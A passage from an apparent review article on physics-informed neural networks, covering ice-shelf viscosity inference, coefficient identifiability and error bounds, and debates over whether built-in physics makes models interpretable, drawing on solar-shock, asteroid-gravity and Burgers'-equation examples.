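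But the training data already contained physics. ERA5 comes partly from a model that solves the equations of the atmosphere, and neural operators usually learn from the output of conventional solvers. The tests show that networks can learn physical relationships from such data, but not whether they could do so from raw observations alone.

Including the equations seems to help with fine detail. NeuralGCM keeps a realistic energy spectrum down to the limit of its grid, unlike the purely data-driven models in the comparison, though it takes about six times as much computation to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. Its hydrostatic imbalance still falls short of ERA5's by about as much as Pangu-Weather's does. Some of the missing detail may be recoverable without equations. Pasquini and colleagues point to a newer version of Bris whose loss penalises errors in the energy at each scale, which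 improved the fine structure of its forecasts. They had not yet tested whether it also restores the balances.

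## Antarctic ice shelves: when the equation itself is in doubt

Weather models can be compared with well-established equations, but the equations for Antarctic ice include its viscosity, or resistance to flow, which nobody knows accurately. Ice flows slowly outwards from the continent under its own weight and floats on the sea in sheets called ice shelves. The shelves hold back the ice behind them, so forecasts of sea level depend on how they deform, which depends on their viscosity. No one can measure that directly across a whole shelf.

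Most ice models calculate the viscosity from Glen's flow law,

ε̇ = A·τⁿ,

where τ is the stress in the ice and ε̇ is the strain rate, the rate at which the ice deforms. A describes how soft the ice is. The exponent n is usually set to 3, so doubling the stress makes the ice deform eight times faster. Millstein, Minchew and Pegler (2022), in *Ice viscosity is more sensitive to stress than commonly assumed*, call the law "largely untested". According to *High-dimensional flow law parameter calibration and uncertainty quantification over Antarctic ice shelves*, both A and n have large uncertainties for natural ice.

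*Deep learning the flow law of Antarctic ice shelves* (Wang, Lai, Prior and Cowen-Breen, *Science*, 2025) uses a PINN to infer the viscosity of the ice from observations. Yongji Wang and Ching-Yao Lai also worked on the search for fluid singularities. The ice-shelf study is among the best arguments for calling PINNs interpretable, because the network produces a map of a physical quantity that a glaciologist can read.

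### From satellite data to viscosity

The researchers studied five ice shelves, using satellite images and airborne radar from 2007 to 2018, according to Stanford University's *AI reveals insights into the flow of Antarctic ice* (2025). Wang and Lai (2025), in *DIFFICE-jax*, describe the software. Its networks take a position and output the horizontal velocities u and v, the thickness h and the viscosity μ. The loss compares the velocities and thickness with measurements, but there are no measurements of μ. The only information about μ comes from the governing equations, which balance the forces in the two horizontal directions. Along x, the balance is

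[2μh(2u_x + v_y)]_x + [μh(u_y + v_x)]_y = ρ(1 − ρ/ρ_w)g·h·h_x,

where ρ and ρ_w are the densities of ice and seawater and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The left side contains the forces from stretching and shearing. The right side is the force that makes the ice spread under its own weight.

For a shelf that flows only along x and ends freely in the sea, the equation can be solved for the viscosity:

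μ = ρ(1 − ρ/ρ_w)g·h/(8u_x).

Ice that is 300 metres thick and stretches by 0.2% a year therefore has a viscosity, μ, of about 6 × 10¹⁴ pascal-seconds. On a real shelf, the forces in both directions interact, and the PINN has to find μ everywhere at once. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning On Polar Ice* (2024) notes that an earlier version of the study made no assumption about how μ depends on the strain rate. This meant the researchers could test Glen's law against the result.

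The data need careful treatment because μ in the formula depends on the slope of the velocity, so even small velocity errors can matter. Wang and Lai report that the network's velocities and thicknesses match the data to within about 1–3%. If the ice moves at 1,000 metres a year and the velocity is off by 1%, in waves 50 km long, the strain rate is off by up to 0.13 percentage points a year, nearly two-thirds of the 0.2% in the example. Part of the mismatch is presumably measurement noise that the network rightly smooths out, but the size of the mismatch doesn't show how much.

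Wang and Lai warn that PINNs often overfit noisy observations. To counter this, their software adds data and collocation points where the errors are large. It also divides large shelves, such as the Ross, into regions with separate networks, because a single network misses too much detail.

### Compressed and stretched ice

Close to land, the ice is under compression. *Accessing ice effective viscosity using physics-informed deep learning* (2023), an earlier conference abstract by Wang and Lai, reported that ice there closely follows power laws with exponents between 1 and 3, as in laboratory experiments. But the compression zone covers less than 5% of the shelves. The rest stretches as it moves out to sea and does not follow the same law. The *Science* study concluded that this ice is anisotropic, meaning that its properties differ with direction. Standard models use the same viscosity in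 all directions.

The evidence for the method is stronger than the evidence for this interpretation. The *DIFFICE-jax* documentation includes a test on an artificial rectangular shelf, where the user can compare the viscosity the PINN infers with the one chosen for the test. Wang, Pomerantz and colleagues had earlier tried the approach on an idealised example with noisy, sparse data in *Inferring flow law of ice shelves using physics-informed neural networks*. Such tests show whether the network can recover the viscosity when the equations are right, but not whether the equations describe real ice.

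The small residual on real shelves shows only that the inferred viscosity is consistent with the velocity and thickness under the assumed equations, though Wang and Lai also take it as a sign that the viscosity is accurate. Raissi and colleagues could compare the coefficients they recovered from a cylinder wake with the values used in the simulation, but nobody has such values for a real shelf. The agreement with laboratory results is better evidence, because the training did not require it. However, that agreement applies to the compression zone, not to the stretched ice that the new finding is about.

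The interpretation of the stretched ice has changed. In *Discovery of ice shelf rheology via physics-informed neural network*, Wang, Cowen-Breen and Lai described it as a perfect plastic, which flows at one fixed stress whatever the strain rate. The 2023 abstract described complex behaviour, with some areas that appeared anisotropic. By 2025, the researchers considered most of each shelf anisotropic.

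The simplified shelf suggests one way ordinary ice could look plastic. Its stress, 2μu_x, depends only on its thickness. If the thickness is nearly uniform but some of the ice is warmer and softer, the strain rate varies while the stress stays nearly constant. A graph of stress against strain rate is then nearly flat, as for a perfect plastic, even if all the ice obeys Glen's law with n = 3. Inferring a flow law from a viscosity map therefore requires knowing how other properties, such as temperature, vary across the map.

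Anisotropy can be tested in principle because an isotropic model has one unknown viscosity but must satisfy two force balances. If no single viscosity satisfies both, something in the isotropic model is wrong. An anisotropic model has at least two viscosities, so a close fit is easier to achieve and is weaker evidence for that particular model.

Riel (2025), in *How does Antarctic ice deform?*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, says the results reveal complexities beyond the traditional understanding. Millstein and colleagues, using satellite observations of Antarctic shelves, had instead kept Glen's law but found that ice is more sensitive to stress than n = 3 implies. Ice can become anisotropic when its crystals line up, so physical samples could help decide between these explanations. According to Stanford's account, the researchers don't yet know the cause.

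### Model error that the residual misses

An inferred viscosity can compensate for errors elsewhere in the equation. In the simplified shelf, suppose air in the ice lowers its average density to 900 kg/m³, but the user assumes 917. The formula contains the small difference between the densities of ice and seawater, so this 2% error makes the inferred viscosity about 12% too low. The residual is still zero because the lower viscosity exactly offsets the weaker assumed force.

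A missing force has a similar effect. If the shelf rests on an uncharted rock that cancels 30% of the spreading force upstream, the ice there stretches more slowly. A model without the rock fits the slower stretching with stiffer ice and overestimates the viscosity by 43%.

In a forward problem, the coefficients are fixed, so the mistake distorts the solution instead. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, measured this by training PINNs with deliberately wrong coefficients. They compared these with correctly specified PINNs before the final stage of training.

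| Problem | Difference between PINN solutions | Difference between exact solutions | Loss with the wrong coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.6% to 8.0% | 0.25% to 7.3% | Same or lower |
| Convection–diffusion | 1.9% to 40% | 1.5% to 35% | Higher, by up to about four times |
| Flow in a box, Re = 400 | 26% to 71% | Not reported | Within the variation between random starts |

In the last problem, a sliding lid drives the fluid in a square box. With coefficient errors of 5% to 100%, the loss was between 0.0071 and 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the correct value. The wrong coefficient can't explain all of the large differences in the solution, because even the networks with the correct coefficient differed from reference data by 10% to 63%.

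The Burgers results are easier to interpret because the PINNs differed by about as much as the exact solutions. But comparing two networks would not reliably reveal that one had the wrong viscosity. With a 50% error in the viscosity, networks trained with the wrong value differed from correct ones by less than correct networks with different random starts differed from one another. The effect of the wrong viscosity exceeded this variation only after further training.

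McShannon and Dietrich also found a way to recover the coefficient that a trained network actually obeys. For Burgers' equation, write the residual as A − νB, with A = u_t + u·u_x and B = u_xx. The viscosity that makes the mean squared residual smallest is

ν̂ = (A·B)/(B·B),

where the dots mean multiplying the values at each test point and adding the results. Networks for the box flow that they had trained at Re = 150 but labelled as Re = 100 gave values between 149 and 152. For Burgers' equation, a statistical test based on ν̂ caught every error of 2% or more and wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks.

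This test can catch a typing error or a mix-up of units, but it compares the network with its documentation, not with the physical system. It can also miss a wrong value that appears in both the network's design and the equation. In such cases, at the precision their training reached, McShannon and Dietrich could not detect errors of up to 2% in the scaling rate for the singularity profiles of the CCF equation.

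If the equation may be incomplete, researchers can let the network learn a correction from data. *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (2026) does this for neural operators and reports substantially smaller errors on four problems. However, the correction can account for part of the effect of an unknown coefficient.

For example, adding an unknown leakage rate c to the equation for the leaky metal bar gives u_t = D·u_xx − cu. If the starting profile is sin(πx), the measurements determine only the total decay rate, π²D + c, which is 10.87. The correct values, D = 1 and c = 1, fit perfectly, but so do D = 0.5 and c = 5.93. *A Statistician's Overview of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2025) warns that a correction term requires enough prior knowledge of the scale on which the discrepancy varies.

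### Different answers with the same residual

A quantity is identifiable if the equation and ideal measurements allow only one value. The equation

μu″ = f

describes a string with tension μ that sags into the shape u under a load f. If only u is measured, doubling both μ and f changes neither the shape nor the residual, since a tighter string under a heavier load sags by the same amount. If both can vary along the string, any positive μ(x) works, with f = μu″. Even perfect measurements of u cannot settle the matter, but knowing a nonzero load at one point would determine a constant tension.

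The ice-shelf problem avoids this ambiguity because the spreading force follows from the measured thickness and the assumed densities. On land, a similar ambiguity can return because friction between the ice and the ground is also unknown. Even on a shelf, the viscosity is uncertain where the ice hardly stretches. If the strain rate is 0.02% a year, give or take 0.01%, the viscosity of the simplified shelf could be anywhere from two-thirds to twice the estimate.

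The survey *Harnessing AI for Inverse Partial Differential Equation Problems* (2026) calls solutions recovered from incomplete and noisy observations "inherently non-unique". It recommends that uncertainty estimates account for this non-uniqueness as well as measurement noise and errors in the form of the equation.

Zhang and Tao (*Beyond Field Accuracy*, 2026) studied how well noisy data determine a coefficient when the equation is correct. They used 200 readings per experiment, with noise equal to 30% of the signal's standard deviation. They gave the same readings to a PINN and to a conventional solver that adjusted the coefficient to fit the data.

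| Equation and unknown coefficient | Average error, conventional solver | Average error, PINN |
|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn, reaction coefficient | 2.4% | 9.8% |
| Buckley–Leverett, mobility ratio | 7.3% | 10.6% |
| Burgers, viscosity | 17.3% | 13.8% |

Even with the exact equation and the same fine grid used to generate the data, the conventional solver's estimate of the viscosity in Burgers' equation was 17% off. These readings evidently contain little information about the viscosity, so a better network alone is unlikely to make the estimate accurate.

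An accurate solution doesn't guarantee an accurate coefficient either. Across 24 PINNs, Zhang and Tao found almost no correlation (0.057) between the error in the solution and the error in the coefficient. The formula for ν̂ helps to explain this. If r is the residual at the true coefficient ν, then

ν̂ − ν = (r·B)/(B·B).

The residual shifts the fitted coefficient only to the extent that it has the same shape as B, the term that the coefficient multiplies. For the heat equation with D = 1, a residual equal to 1% of u_xx shifts the best-fitting D by 0.01. A residual ten times larger has no effect on D if its product with u_xx averages to zero, as the product of sin(3πx) and sin(πx) does. Zhang and Tao used a more general version of this calculation on 240 newly trained PINNs, and it correctly showed whether the coefficient was too high or too low in 237. But the calculation requires the true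 coefficient, so a user can't apply it to a real ice shelf.

### Bounding the error of an inferred quantity

Katende (2026), in *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty*, gives an error bound for an inferred quantity q, such as a coefficient or an unknown source:

error in q ≤ C·(data residual + equation residual + boundary residual + noise)ᵖ.

The data residual is the distance between the solution and the measurements, and the noise term is an upper limit on the measurement error. C is a stability constant, and the power p is greater than 0 and at most 1. If the sum in brackets falls by a factor of 100, the bound falls by the same factor when p = 1, but only by a factor of 10 when p = ½.

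The proof assumes that, for every candidate solution in a chosen admissible set, the error in q is at most C times the p-th power of the sum of the equation residual, the boundary residual and the distance from the noise-free measurements. A user has only noisy measurements, but these differ from the noise-free ones by at most the noise limit. The distance from the noise-free measurements is therefore at most the data residual plus the noise limit, and substituting that sum for the distance gives the bound.

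This assumption requires q to be identifiable. For the string, (μ, f) and (2μ, 2f) both make the right-hand side zero when there is no noise, so no finite C can make it as large as the difference between them. The admissible set has to exclude one of the pairs, for example by fixing μ in advance.

The error bound also requires the governing equation to be correct. If a model of the leaky bar leaves out the leakage, noise-free data can give a bound of zero on the error in the inferred conductivity, although the actual error is 0.10. Katende leaves tests with realistic model error to future work.

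Finally, the admissible set usually has to limit how finely q can vary. Katende's first test recovers the source q in −u″ = q from measurements of u, with C = 1,838, and allows only ten sine waves in the source. The finest, sin(10πx), produces a response in u that is 987 times smaller, so a small error in u can hide a large error in q. C is 1.9 times larger than 987, mostly because u is measured at only 35 of the 120 grid points. With 20 waves, C would be about four times larger, and with no limit on the number of waves, no finite C would work for p = 1.

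Katende uses the bound, with extra weights and a term for unfinished training, to decide whether a learned answer should replace a conventional one. The rule accepts the learned answer only if its calculated error limit is no larger than the conventional one's. In 21,000 trials, the rule was safe but very cautious. It accepted 1,235 learned answers, 1,221 of which were more accurate than the conventional ones, but rejected 11,499 others that were also more accurate.

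Katende created the learned answers in the trials by altering the true source rather than by training neural networks, and in some cases made the solution inconsistent with that source. For a separate problem with an unknown coefficient, Katende calculated C at the true coefficient, which a user wouldn't know. Applying the method to an ice shelf would require a defensible value of C, which the PINN's residual can't provide.

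### What a viscosity map explains

The map is readable because the researchers assigned one of the network's outputs to viscosity and the force balance gives that output a physical meaning. The weights that produce it are still as hard to interpret as those of any other network. Glaciologists can also get the same kind of information about the ice without a neural network by inferring viscosity with the adjoint method, which adjusts a conventional ice model until it matches the observed velocities.

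If the equations and data are good enough, a viscosity map can explain why one part of a shelf stretches faster than another under a similar force. It doesn't explain why the ice there is softer, which could be due to temperature, cracks or the alignment of crystals. The map also doesn't determine how the ice will respond to a change. If the simplified shelf thins by 10%, its stress falls by 10%. With the viscosity fixed at its mapped value, the strain rate also falls by 10%, but under Glen's law with n = 3 it falls by 27%.

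To forecast the shelf's future, glaciologists therefore need a law for how viscosity changes with stress and other conditions. They could test a proposed law by inferring it from one period's data and then predicting the velocities after the shelf has thinned or lost part of its front, without refitting the viscosity.

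## A solar shock and an asteroid's gravity: does physics in the training make a network less opaque?

Glaciologists can read the viscosity map of an ice shelf because viscosity is one of the network's outputs. Many advocates of PINNs claim more broadly that including known physics makes the network itself less of a black box. In *Beyond Data-Driven*, a review of PINNs in engineering, astronomy and medicine, Labeb, Sallam and colleagues (2026) write that the equations offer "a natural basis for interpretability". Their reasons are that the parameters a PINN infers have a direct physical meaning, and that researchers can trace a mismatch with measurements to missing physics or poor data instead of treating it as just a statistic.

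*Physics-informed machine learning*, an influential 2021 review by Karniadakis, Kevrekidis and colleagues, proposed "teaching" models the rules of physics so that theory limits what they can learn from data. In *Beyond Classification and Prediction*, the philosopher Helen Meskhidze quotes this proposal and reports that people expect such models to be more interpretable because they include our knowledge of the world from the start. Meskhidze tests this expectation on two cases from astronomy and concludes that it holds for only one.

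### Kinds of transparency

The answer depends on what it means to understand a network. Meskhidze draws on several earlier accounts, including Lipton (2018), which distinguishes three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp it as a whole, decomposable if each of its parts makes sense separately, and algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that trained it. A weighted sum of 10,000 measurements is decomposable but not simulatable, because nobody can keep the whole sum in mind.

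Creel (2020) instead separates functional, structural and run transparency. Functional transparency means knowing the overall rule a program follows. A conventional solver for the heat equation has it, because we know that each step moves the temperature at a grid point towards the average of its neighbours. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency means knowing what happened in one calculation on one machine. Creel argues that neural networks lack functional transparency, because we know how training adjusts the weights but not the rule the trained network uses to turn an input into an output.

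Sullivan (2022) argues that a model's complexity matters less than the evidence connecting it to the phenomenon. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Doctors have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma, so a network that detects melanoma from photographs can add to our understanding even if it is a black box. A network built to detect sexual orientation from faces cannot, because there is little evidence that the two are related.

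Meskhidze replies that a well-established link is not enough, since the network may use a different one. A network could detect planets around other stars from a spurious pattern in the images, even though the images also contain real signs of planets. Boge (2022) makes a related distinction between not knowing how a machine learns and not knowing what it has learned. He adds that a network might use a real pattern that people don't yet have a concept for.

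### The solar termination shock

The solar wind is a stream of charged particles that leaves the Sun faster than the speed of sound. At the termination shock, about 100 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, the wind meets the gas between the stars and suddenly slows to below the speed of sound, which compresses and heats the wind.

Moschou, Hicks and colleagues (2023) modelled the solar shock with a PINN. They trained it with the standard PINN loss on data from PLUTO, a conventional code for simulating gas flows in space. *Physics Informed Neural Networks PINNS*, an account by an engineer who worked on the project, describes using the network to solve an inverse problem, improve a solution with small amounts of data, and predict the flow over time.

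The inverse problem was to find the effective polytropic index, α. In a polytropic gas, pressure is proportional to density to the power α, so temperature is proportional to density to the power α − 1. Without heating or cooling, α is 5/3 for this kind of gas. According to *Polytropic stellar wind models with strongly localized heating* (2026), a lower value represents heating and a higher one cooling.

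For example, if the wind's density falls by a factor of 100 as the wind moves outwards, its temperature falls by a factor of about 22 when α is 5/3, but only by a factor of 1.6 when α is 1.1. The lower index compensates for a heat source that the equations leave out.

The PINN recovered the index to within 1%. Moschou and colleagues write that a PINN can "discover the underlying physics from data". Meskhidze points out that the PINN found only one number in an equation the researchers had supplied, and that they could check it against the value in the PLUTO simulation. The index also doesn't identify what heats the wind, because different processes can produce the same value.

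### Why the loss doesn't make the network transparent

Meskhidze considers two ways the physics might have made this network easier to understand. The first is that a PINN can match an ordinary network with fewer neurons. But a tenfold reduction makes little difference when tens of thousands remain, and Meskhidze argues that the number of neurons affects only run transparency.

The second is that the network follows known principles. Meskhidze argues that this would give us functional transparency only if we knew how the network uses those principles, and its developers don't. They don't even know how training balances the terms of the loss, which can differ by several orders of magnitude. Moschou and colleagues doubt that adjusting the weights on these terms will solve the problem. They cite Fuks and Tchelepi (2020), whose PINN for a flow with shocks converged only after they changed the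 type of equation. This fits the calculation for Burgers' equation, in which the mean squared residual of a nearly perfect solution grows without limit as the shock gets sharper.

Meskhidze's argument combines two questions: whether the network respects the equation, and how the network uses it. A user can test the first by computing the residual, regardless of how training weighted the terms of the loss. A simpler argument settles the second. The loss is not part of the trained network, so if someone copied the PINN's final weights into an ordinary network of the same shape, the two would be identical, and neither could be easier to understand from the inside. Including the equation in the loss does help explain why the output roughly satisfies it, because training penalised outputs that didn't. In Lipton's terms, that is a gain in algorithmic transparency.

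Meskhidze also says that an ordinary network trained on the same data could predict the index similarly well. This understates what the PINN adds. An ordinary network that outputs the wind's density and velocity contains no polytropic index. In a typical inverse PINN, the index is a separate adjustable number with a clear meaning, which supports Labeb and colleagues' first reason.

But that number belongs to the equation, not to the network, and a researcher can calculate it without one. If p and ρ are the pressure and density at two points in the smooth part of the wind, then

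α = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(ρ₁/ρ₂).

If the density falls by a factor of 100 and the pressure by a factor of 158, α is 1.1. We can't learn anything from this value about the weights that produce the rest of the flow.

### When a simulation can replace an explanation

Meskhidze doesn't regard the opacity of the shock network as a problem. The network is a fast substitute for a calculation that scientists already understand, and they can run PLUTO if they want an explanation. For the same reason, it doesn't matter which patterns in the data the network relies on, as long as the index is right.

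This is a reasonable position if someone does run the simulation. After inferring an index from spacecraft measurements, for example, a researcher could put it into PLUTO and compare the resulting flow with the measurements. Training the PINN several times and getting the same answer would be a much weaker check. *Validation of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in a One-Dimensional Magnetohydrodynamic Inverse Problem* (2026) describes a PINN that reconstructed the velocity and magnetic field throughout a conducting fluid from magnetic readings at one boundary. The best version was usually accurate, but a basic PINN and a version with a different optimiser failed to recover the interior. Some errors also recurred reliably, so consistent convergence to one solution did not show that the solution was right. The researchers knew the true interior fields in this test, which they wouldn't in a real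 experiment.

A simulation also can't rule out an error it shares with the network. If the heating of the real solar wind varies with distance, a PINN and a PLUTO run that both assume a single index will be wrong in the same way. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that either is right, though a poor fit to the measurements could reveal the error.

### Three versions of a gravity network

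Meskhidze's second case concerns landing spacecraft on asteroids. To plan a landing, engineers need to know the gravity close to the surface. For planets, they usually describe gravity with spherical harmonics, a sum of standard patterns. This sum can diverge close to an irregular asteroid, inside the smallest sphere that encloses all its mass. Another method treats the asteroid as a polyhedron with many flat faces and calculates its pull exactly. This method works down to the surface, but the user has to assume a density for the interior.

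Martin and Schaub developed a series of PINNs for this problem. The first outputs the gravitational potential U. Automatic differentiation then gives the acceleration, a = −∇U, and the loss compares this with known accelerations. For the second version, they added constraints to the loss to cope with noisy data and chose better inputs. Meskhidze reports that they also changed the connections between neurons so that training would converge.

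In *The Physics-Informed Neural Network Gravity Model*, Martin and Schaub (2023) present the third version of the model. They made five changes one after another and measured the error after each, using data on the asteroid Eros up to 15 radii from its centre.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Error near 15 radii |
|---|---|---|
| None (second version) | | almost 1% |
| Inputs that can't grow without limit | Large distances destabilise the network | 0.2% |
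| Percentage error added to the loss | Errors near the surface dominate training | 0.05% |
| Network learns the potential multiplied by distance | The potential becomes too small to represent | 0.01% |
| Output blends into a known formula beyond the data | Predictions diverge outside the training range | 0.03% |
| Known formula added to the network's output | The network has to relearn simple physics | 0.001% |

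The fourth change slightly increased the error at this distance but made the predictions reliable further out. The second change works because gravity at ten radii is only about a hundredth as strong as at one radius, so a 1% error there adds only about a hundredth as much to an absolute error. Meskhidze describes the second change as a switch from percentage error to root-mean-square error, which would have had the opposite effect.

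Martin and Schaub then tested the networks on a simulated asteroid shaped like Eros. They made its density uneven by adding a tenth of its mass to one side and removing the same amount from the other.

| Model | Average error at the surface | Average error outside the enclosing sphere | Average position error over a 24-hour orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedron with constant density | 23% | about 1% | 2,270 m |
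| Second network | 0.2% | about 1% | 363 m |
| Third network | 0.18% | less than 0.005% | 38 m |

The polyhedron is the easiest of the three to understand, but it is the least accurate because its assumption about the density is wrong. The test favoured the networks because they trained on about 300,000 exact values, including one for every face of the asteroid, and the surface test used those same faces. Martin and Schaub left tests on real measurements to future work.

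### Physics that holds for any weights

Meskhidze argues that physics does improve interpretability in this case, because scientists need more transparency and Martin and Schaub achieved more. The need is greater because the usual formulas fail close to an asteroid and scientists have no simulation to use instead. Martin and Schaub watched how the loss behaved, changed the architecture and added physical principles. This gave them control over the parts of the model and more reason to believe that it uses the real relationship between the data and the gravitational field.

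The first reason overstates the contrast with the solar shock. Newton's law gives the gravity of any known distribution of mass, and Martin and Schaub used it to create their test data. Engineers lack data about the asteroid's interior rather than a theory of its gravity, and a spacecraft can provide some of that data by measuring accelerations as it approaches.

The second reason is mostly evidence that the output is reliable. A lower error after a design change does not show how the network calculates the potential. Researchers could also refine an ordinary network step by step, and Meskhidze accepts that some of the changes would work there too.

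But there is a better argument for Meskhidze's conclusion. Leaving out an extra weight that applies near the surface, the potential in the third version is

U = U_known + w(r)·U_network,

where U_known is a simple formula, such as the potential of a point mass, and w(r) falls from 1 to 0 around the greatest distance in the training data. An engineer can work out several facts from this design without looking at the network's weights:

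- The model conserves energy, because it calculates the acceleration from a potential. A network that outputs accelerations directly could produce the field (−cy, cx), in which a spacecraft gains energy 2πcr² per unit of mass on every lap of a circle of radius r. No potential can produce such a field.
- Far from the asteroid, the model behaves like the simple formula, whatever the network has learned.
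- In the region where w(r) changes, the model slightly violates Laplace's equation, which the potential should satisfy in empty space. This happens even if U_known and U_network both satisfy the equation, because multiplying a solution by a varying weight generally spoils it.

In Creel's terms, these facts give functional transparency about part of the model's behaviour. A loss term can't give this transparency, because training may not reduce it to zero. The first version already had the first of these properties, although Meskhidze treats it as a case of physics in the loss.

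None of this makes U_network itself readable. In a comparison with other machine-learning models, one version of Martin and Schaub's network had only 2,211 parameters, while an ordinary neural network had 1.3 million. A spherical-harmonic model up to degree 46 has 2,209, but each of its coefficients gives the strength of a known pattern. One of them describes how flattened the body is. The network's weights have no such individual meanings, so having few parameters doesn't make it decomposable.

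An engineer also can't treat U_network as a map of the asteroid's irregularities. Near the surface, the region that matters most for a landing, the extra weight reduces the contribution of the simple formula, which can fit poorly there, and the network supplies the rest. Its output there therefore mixes ordinary gravity with the effects of the asteroid's shape and density.

In an earlier paper that Meskhidze quotes, Martin and Schaub wrote that their network can learn "physically motivated basis functions" for features such as craters and mountain ranges. If so, some of its neurons or combinations of neurons should correspond to those features. Meskhidze cites no examination of the hidden layers that would confirm this.

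### Whether a constrained output counts as understanding

Someone could object that knowing the constraints on an output is already a way of understanding the network. For example, a potential that satisfies Laplace's equation exactly can't have an isolated peak in empty space. An engineer who knows this can reject many predictions without calculating anything and explain why they are impossible.

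This is real understanding of gravity, but it applies equally to every function that satisfies the equation, including a sum of spherical harmonics. It doesn't explain what distinguishes this network from other models. That becomes a problem when the network makes a mistake. Suppose it overstates the pull above a crater by 2%, while its potential still satisfies Laplace's equation. The error also satisfies the equation, so the constraint can't reveal it or help an engineer find which training data or weights caused it.

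### Interpretability claims in predictive maintenance

A systematic review can show how researchers use the word in practice, across more cases than philosophers can examine closely. In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) reviewed work on detecting faults in machines and predicting when they will fail. They read 212 studies in full and kept 129 for discussion. The studies cover PINNs and other ways of combining physics with machine learning.

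Braun and colleagues found that interpretability was among the most frequently claimed benefits and the least substantiated. Some studies called a model interpretable only because it included physical knowledge, without offering evidence. They write that many of the models remain black boxes that give "negligible insight into how predictions are derived".

They mention a few exceptions, including a 2024 study by Z. Xu and colleagues in which the network's internal representations qualitatively matched known fault frequencies. Engineers can calculate these frequencies without the network. For example, a bearing might have nine balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle on which their centres move. If its inner ring turns 30 times a second, the balls pass a crack in the fixed outer ring about 108 times a second. If part of a network responds strongly at 108 hertz, an engineer has some reason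 to think that it detects such cracks. To test this, the engineer could remove that part and see whether the network stops detecting them.

Several other studies plotted the network's internal representations and showed that healthy and faulty machines formed separate groups. Braun and colleagues don't count this as interpretability in a strict sense. Separate groups show that the network distinguishes the two conditions, but not which features of the vibration it uses.

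How researchers include the physics also matters. Some run a physical model first and give its results to a machine-learning model, as in one battery study that reduced the inputs to six physical parameters. An engineer can understand each input, but the step from the inputs to the prediction may still be a black box. Building the physics into the architecture aligns a model's structure most closely with physical knowledge, though usually for only one type of machine. Putting the physics in the loss only influences training, which is consistent with the contrast between the two astronomy cases.

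Batteries and bearings account for about half of the studies in the review, and Braun and colleagues don't report how many studies claimed interpretability or how many supported the claim. Their verdict is an informed judgement about one branch of engineering, and it would be risky to apply it to fluid dynamics or astronomy without a similar review of those fields.

### Interpretable or explainable

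Part of the disagreement is about words. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) propose separate terms for two properties that researchers often confuse. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and means that people can understand, or at least approximate, how the model gets from input to output. Explainability concerns its scientific content, and means that people can relate the model, or parts of it, to what they know about the subject.

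Newton's law of gravity is both interpretable and explainable. Its form is simple enough to interpret without any data, and physicists can explain its constant as the strength of gravity. The density profiles that astronomers fit to clouds of dark matter are interpretable because the formulas are short, but nobody can fully explain their shape. Gambhir and colleagues think a model must be at least partly interpretable to be explainable, since people have to identify some feature of it before they can relate that feature to physics.

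Gambhir and colleagues describe physics-informed models as more explainable than ordinary machine learning, but less interpretable than a simple formula with a few parameters. The category includes models with physics in the loss function and models whose architecture guarantees a symmetry, and they place it across a wide range of their explainability scale.

By these definitions, the polytropic index makes the shock model more explainable, but the network that outputs the flow is still hard to interpret. The third gravity model combines a simple formula that is both interpretable and explainable with a network that is not very interpretable or explainable. Labeb and colleagues call the equations a basis for interpretability, but the reasons they give mostly support explainability as defined here.

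Gambhir and colleagues agree with Meskhidze that a fast substitute for a known simulation needs little interpretability. But they insist that its users must still find out where it works and how it fails, for example by testing it in limiting cases. For the shock network, users could check whether it gives the right temperatures when α is 5/3 and there is no extra heating.

They also call interpretability a necessary part of trusting a model, which seems too strong for PINNs. Eiras and colleagues proved bounds on the residual that hold at every point of the domain, even though nobody can interpret the networks. A user who only wants to know whether the output satisfies the equation can rely on that proof.

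Finally, Gambhir and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what they will do with an interpretation, because they can easily find a reassuring story in the results afterwards. If no possible finding would change a decision, the interpretation may not be worth the effort. A team planning an asteroid landing could decide beforehand to reject a gravity network if its prediction above the landing site depends mainly on data from the asteroid's far side. The team could test this by retraining the network without those data, even if it never learned what any single neuron does.

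## Inside a network trained on Burgers' equation

Several groups have looked inside trained PINNs for signs of the physics. Much of this work uses Burgers' equation with a small viscosity ν,

u_t + u·u_x = ν·u_xx.

Here u·u_x is the advection term and ν·u_xx is the diffusion term. The usual test starts from u = −sin(πx) on the interval (−1, 1) with ν = 0.01/π (about 0.0032), and the solution forms a narrow front at x = 0.

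A network with a single neuron shows what a readable solution could look like. The smoothed standing shock, û = −tanh(wx), is an exact solution of this equation when w = 1/(2ν), which is about 157 here, so anyone who sees the weight can calculate the viscosity. A larger network can produce practically the same curve from thousands of weights without any of them being 157.

### Matching physical quantities to layers

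Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, tested which layers of a PINN affect which physical quantities. Their network has 3,021 parameters, the same number as the one Raissi and colleagues used for this equation in 2017. They trained it on times from 0 to 1 and chose seven quantities: u, u_t, u_x, u_xx, u·u_x, ν·u_xx and ν itself. They then matched each quantity to one of seven layers:

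1. Increase the weights of one layer by a random percentage, about 8% on average.
2. Recalculate the quantity from the network's output and record its relative change. The viscosity is not an output, so they judged it by its expected effect on the solution.
3. Do the same for the other layers. The layer that causes the largest change wins the trial.
4. After 100 trials, match the quantity to the layer with the most wins.

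They repeated the matching for three other time windows, two of which extend beyond the training period. They called a match stable if the best-matching layer was the same as for the full training period.

| Times | Mean squared residual | Relative error | Stable matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (training period) | 0.00019 | 3.9% | baseline |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.00010 | 5.4% | 2 of 7 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.028 | 5.9% | 2 of 7 |
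| 1 to 2 | 0.33 | 32% | 1 of 7 |

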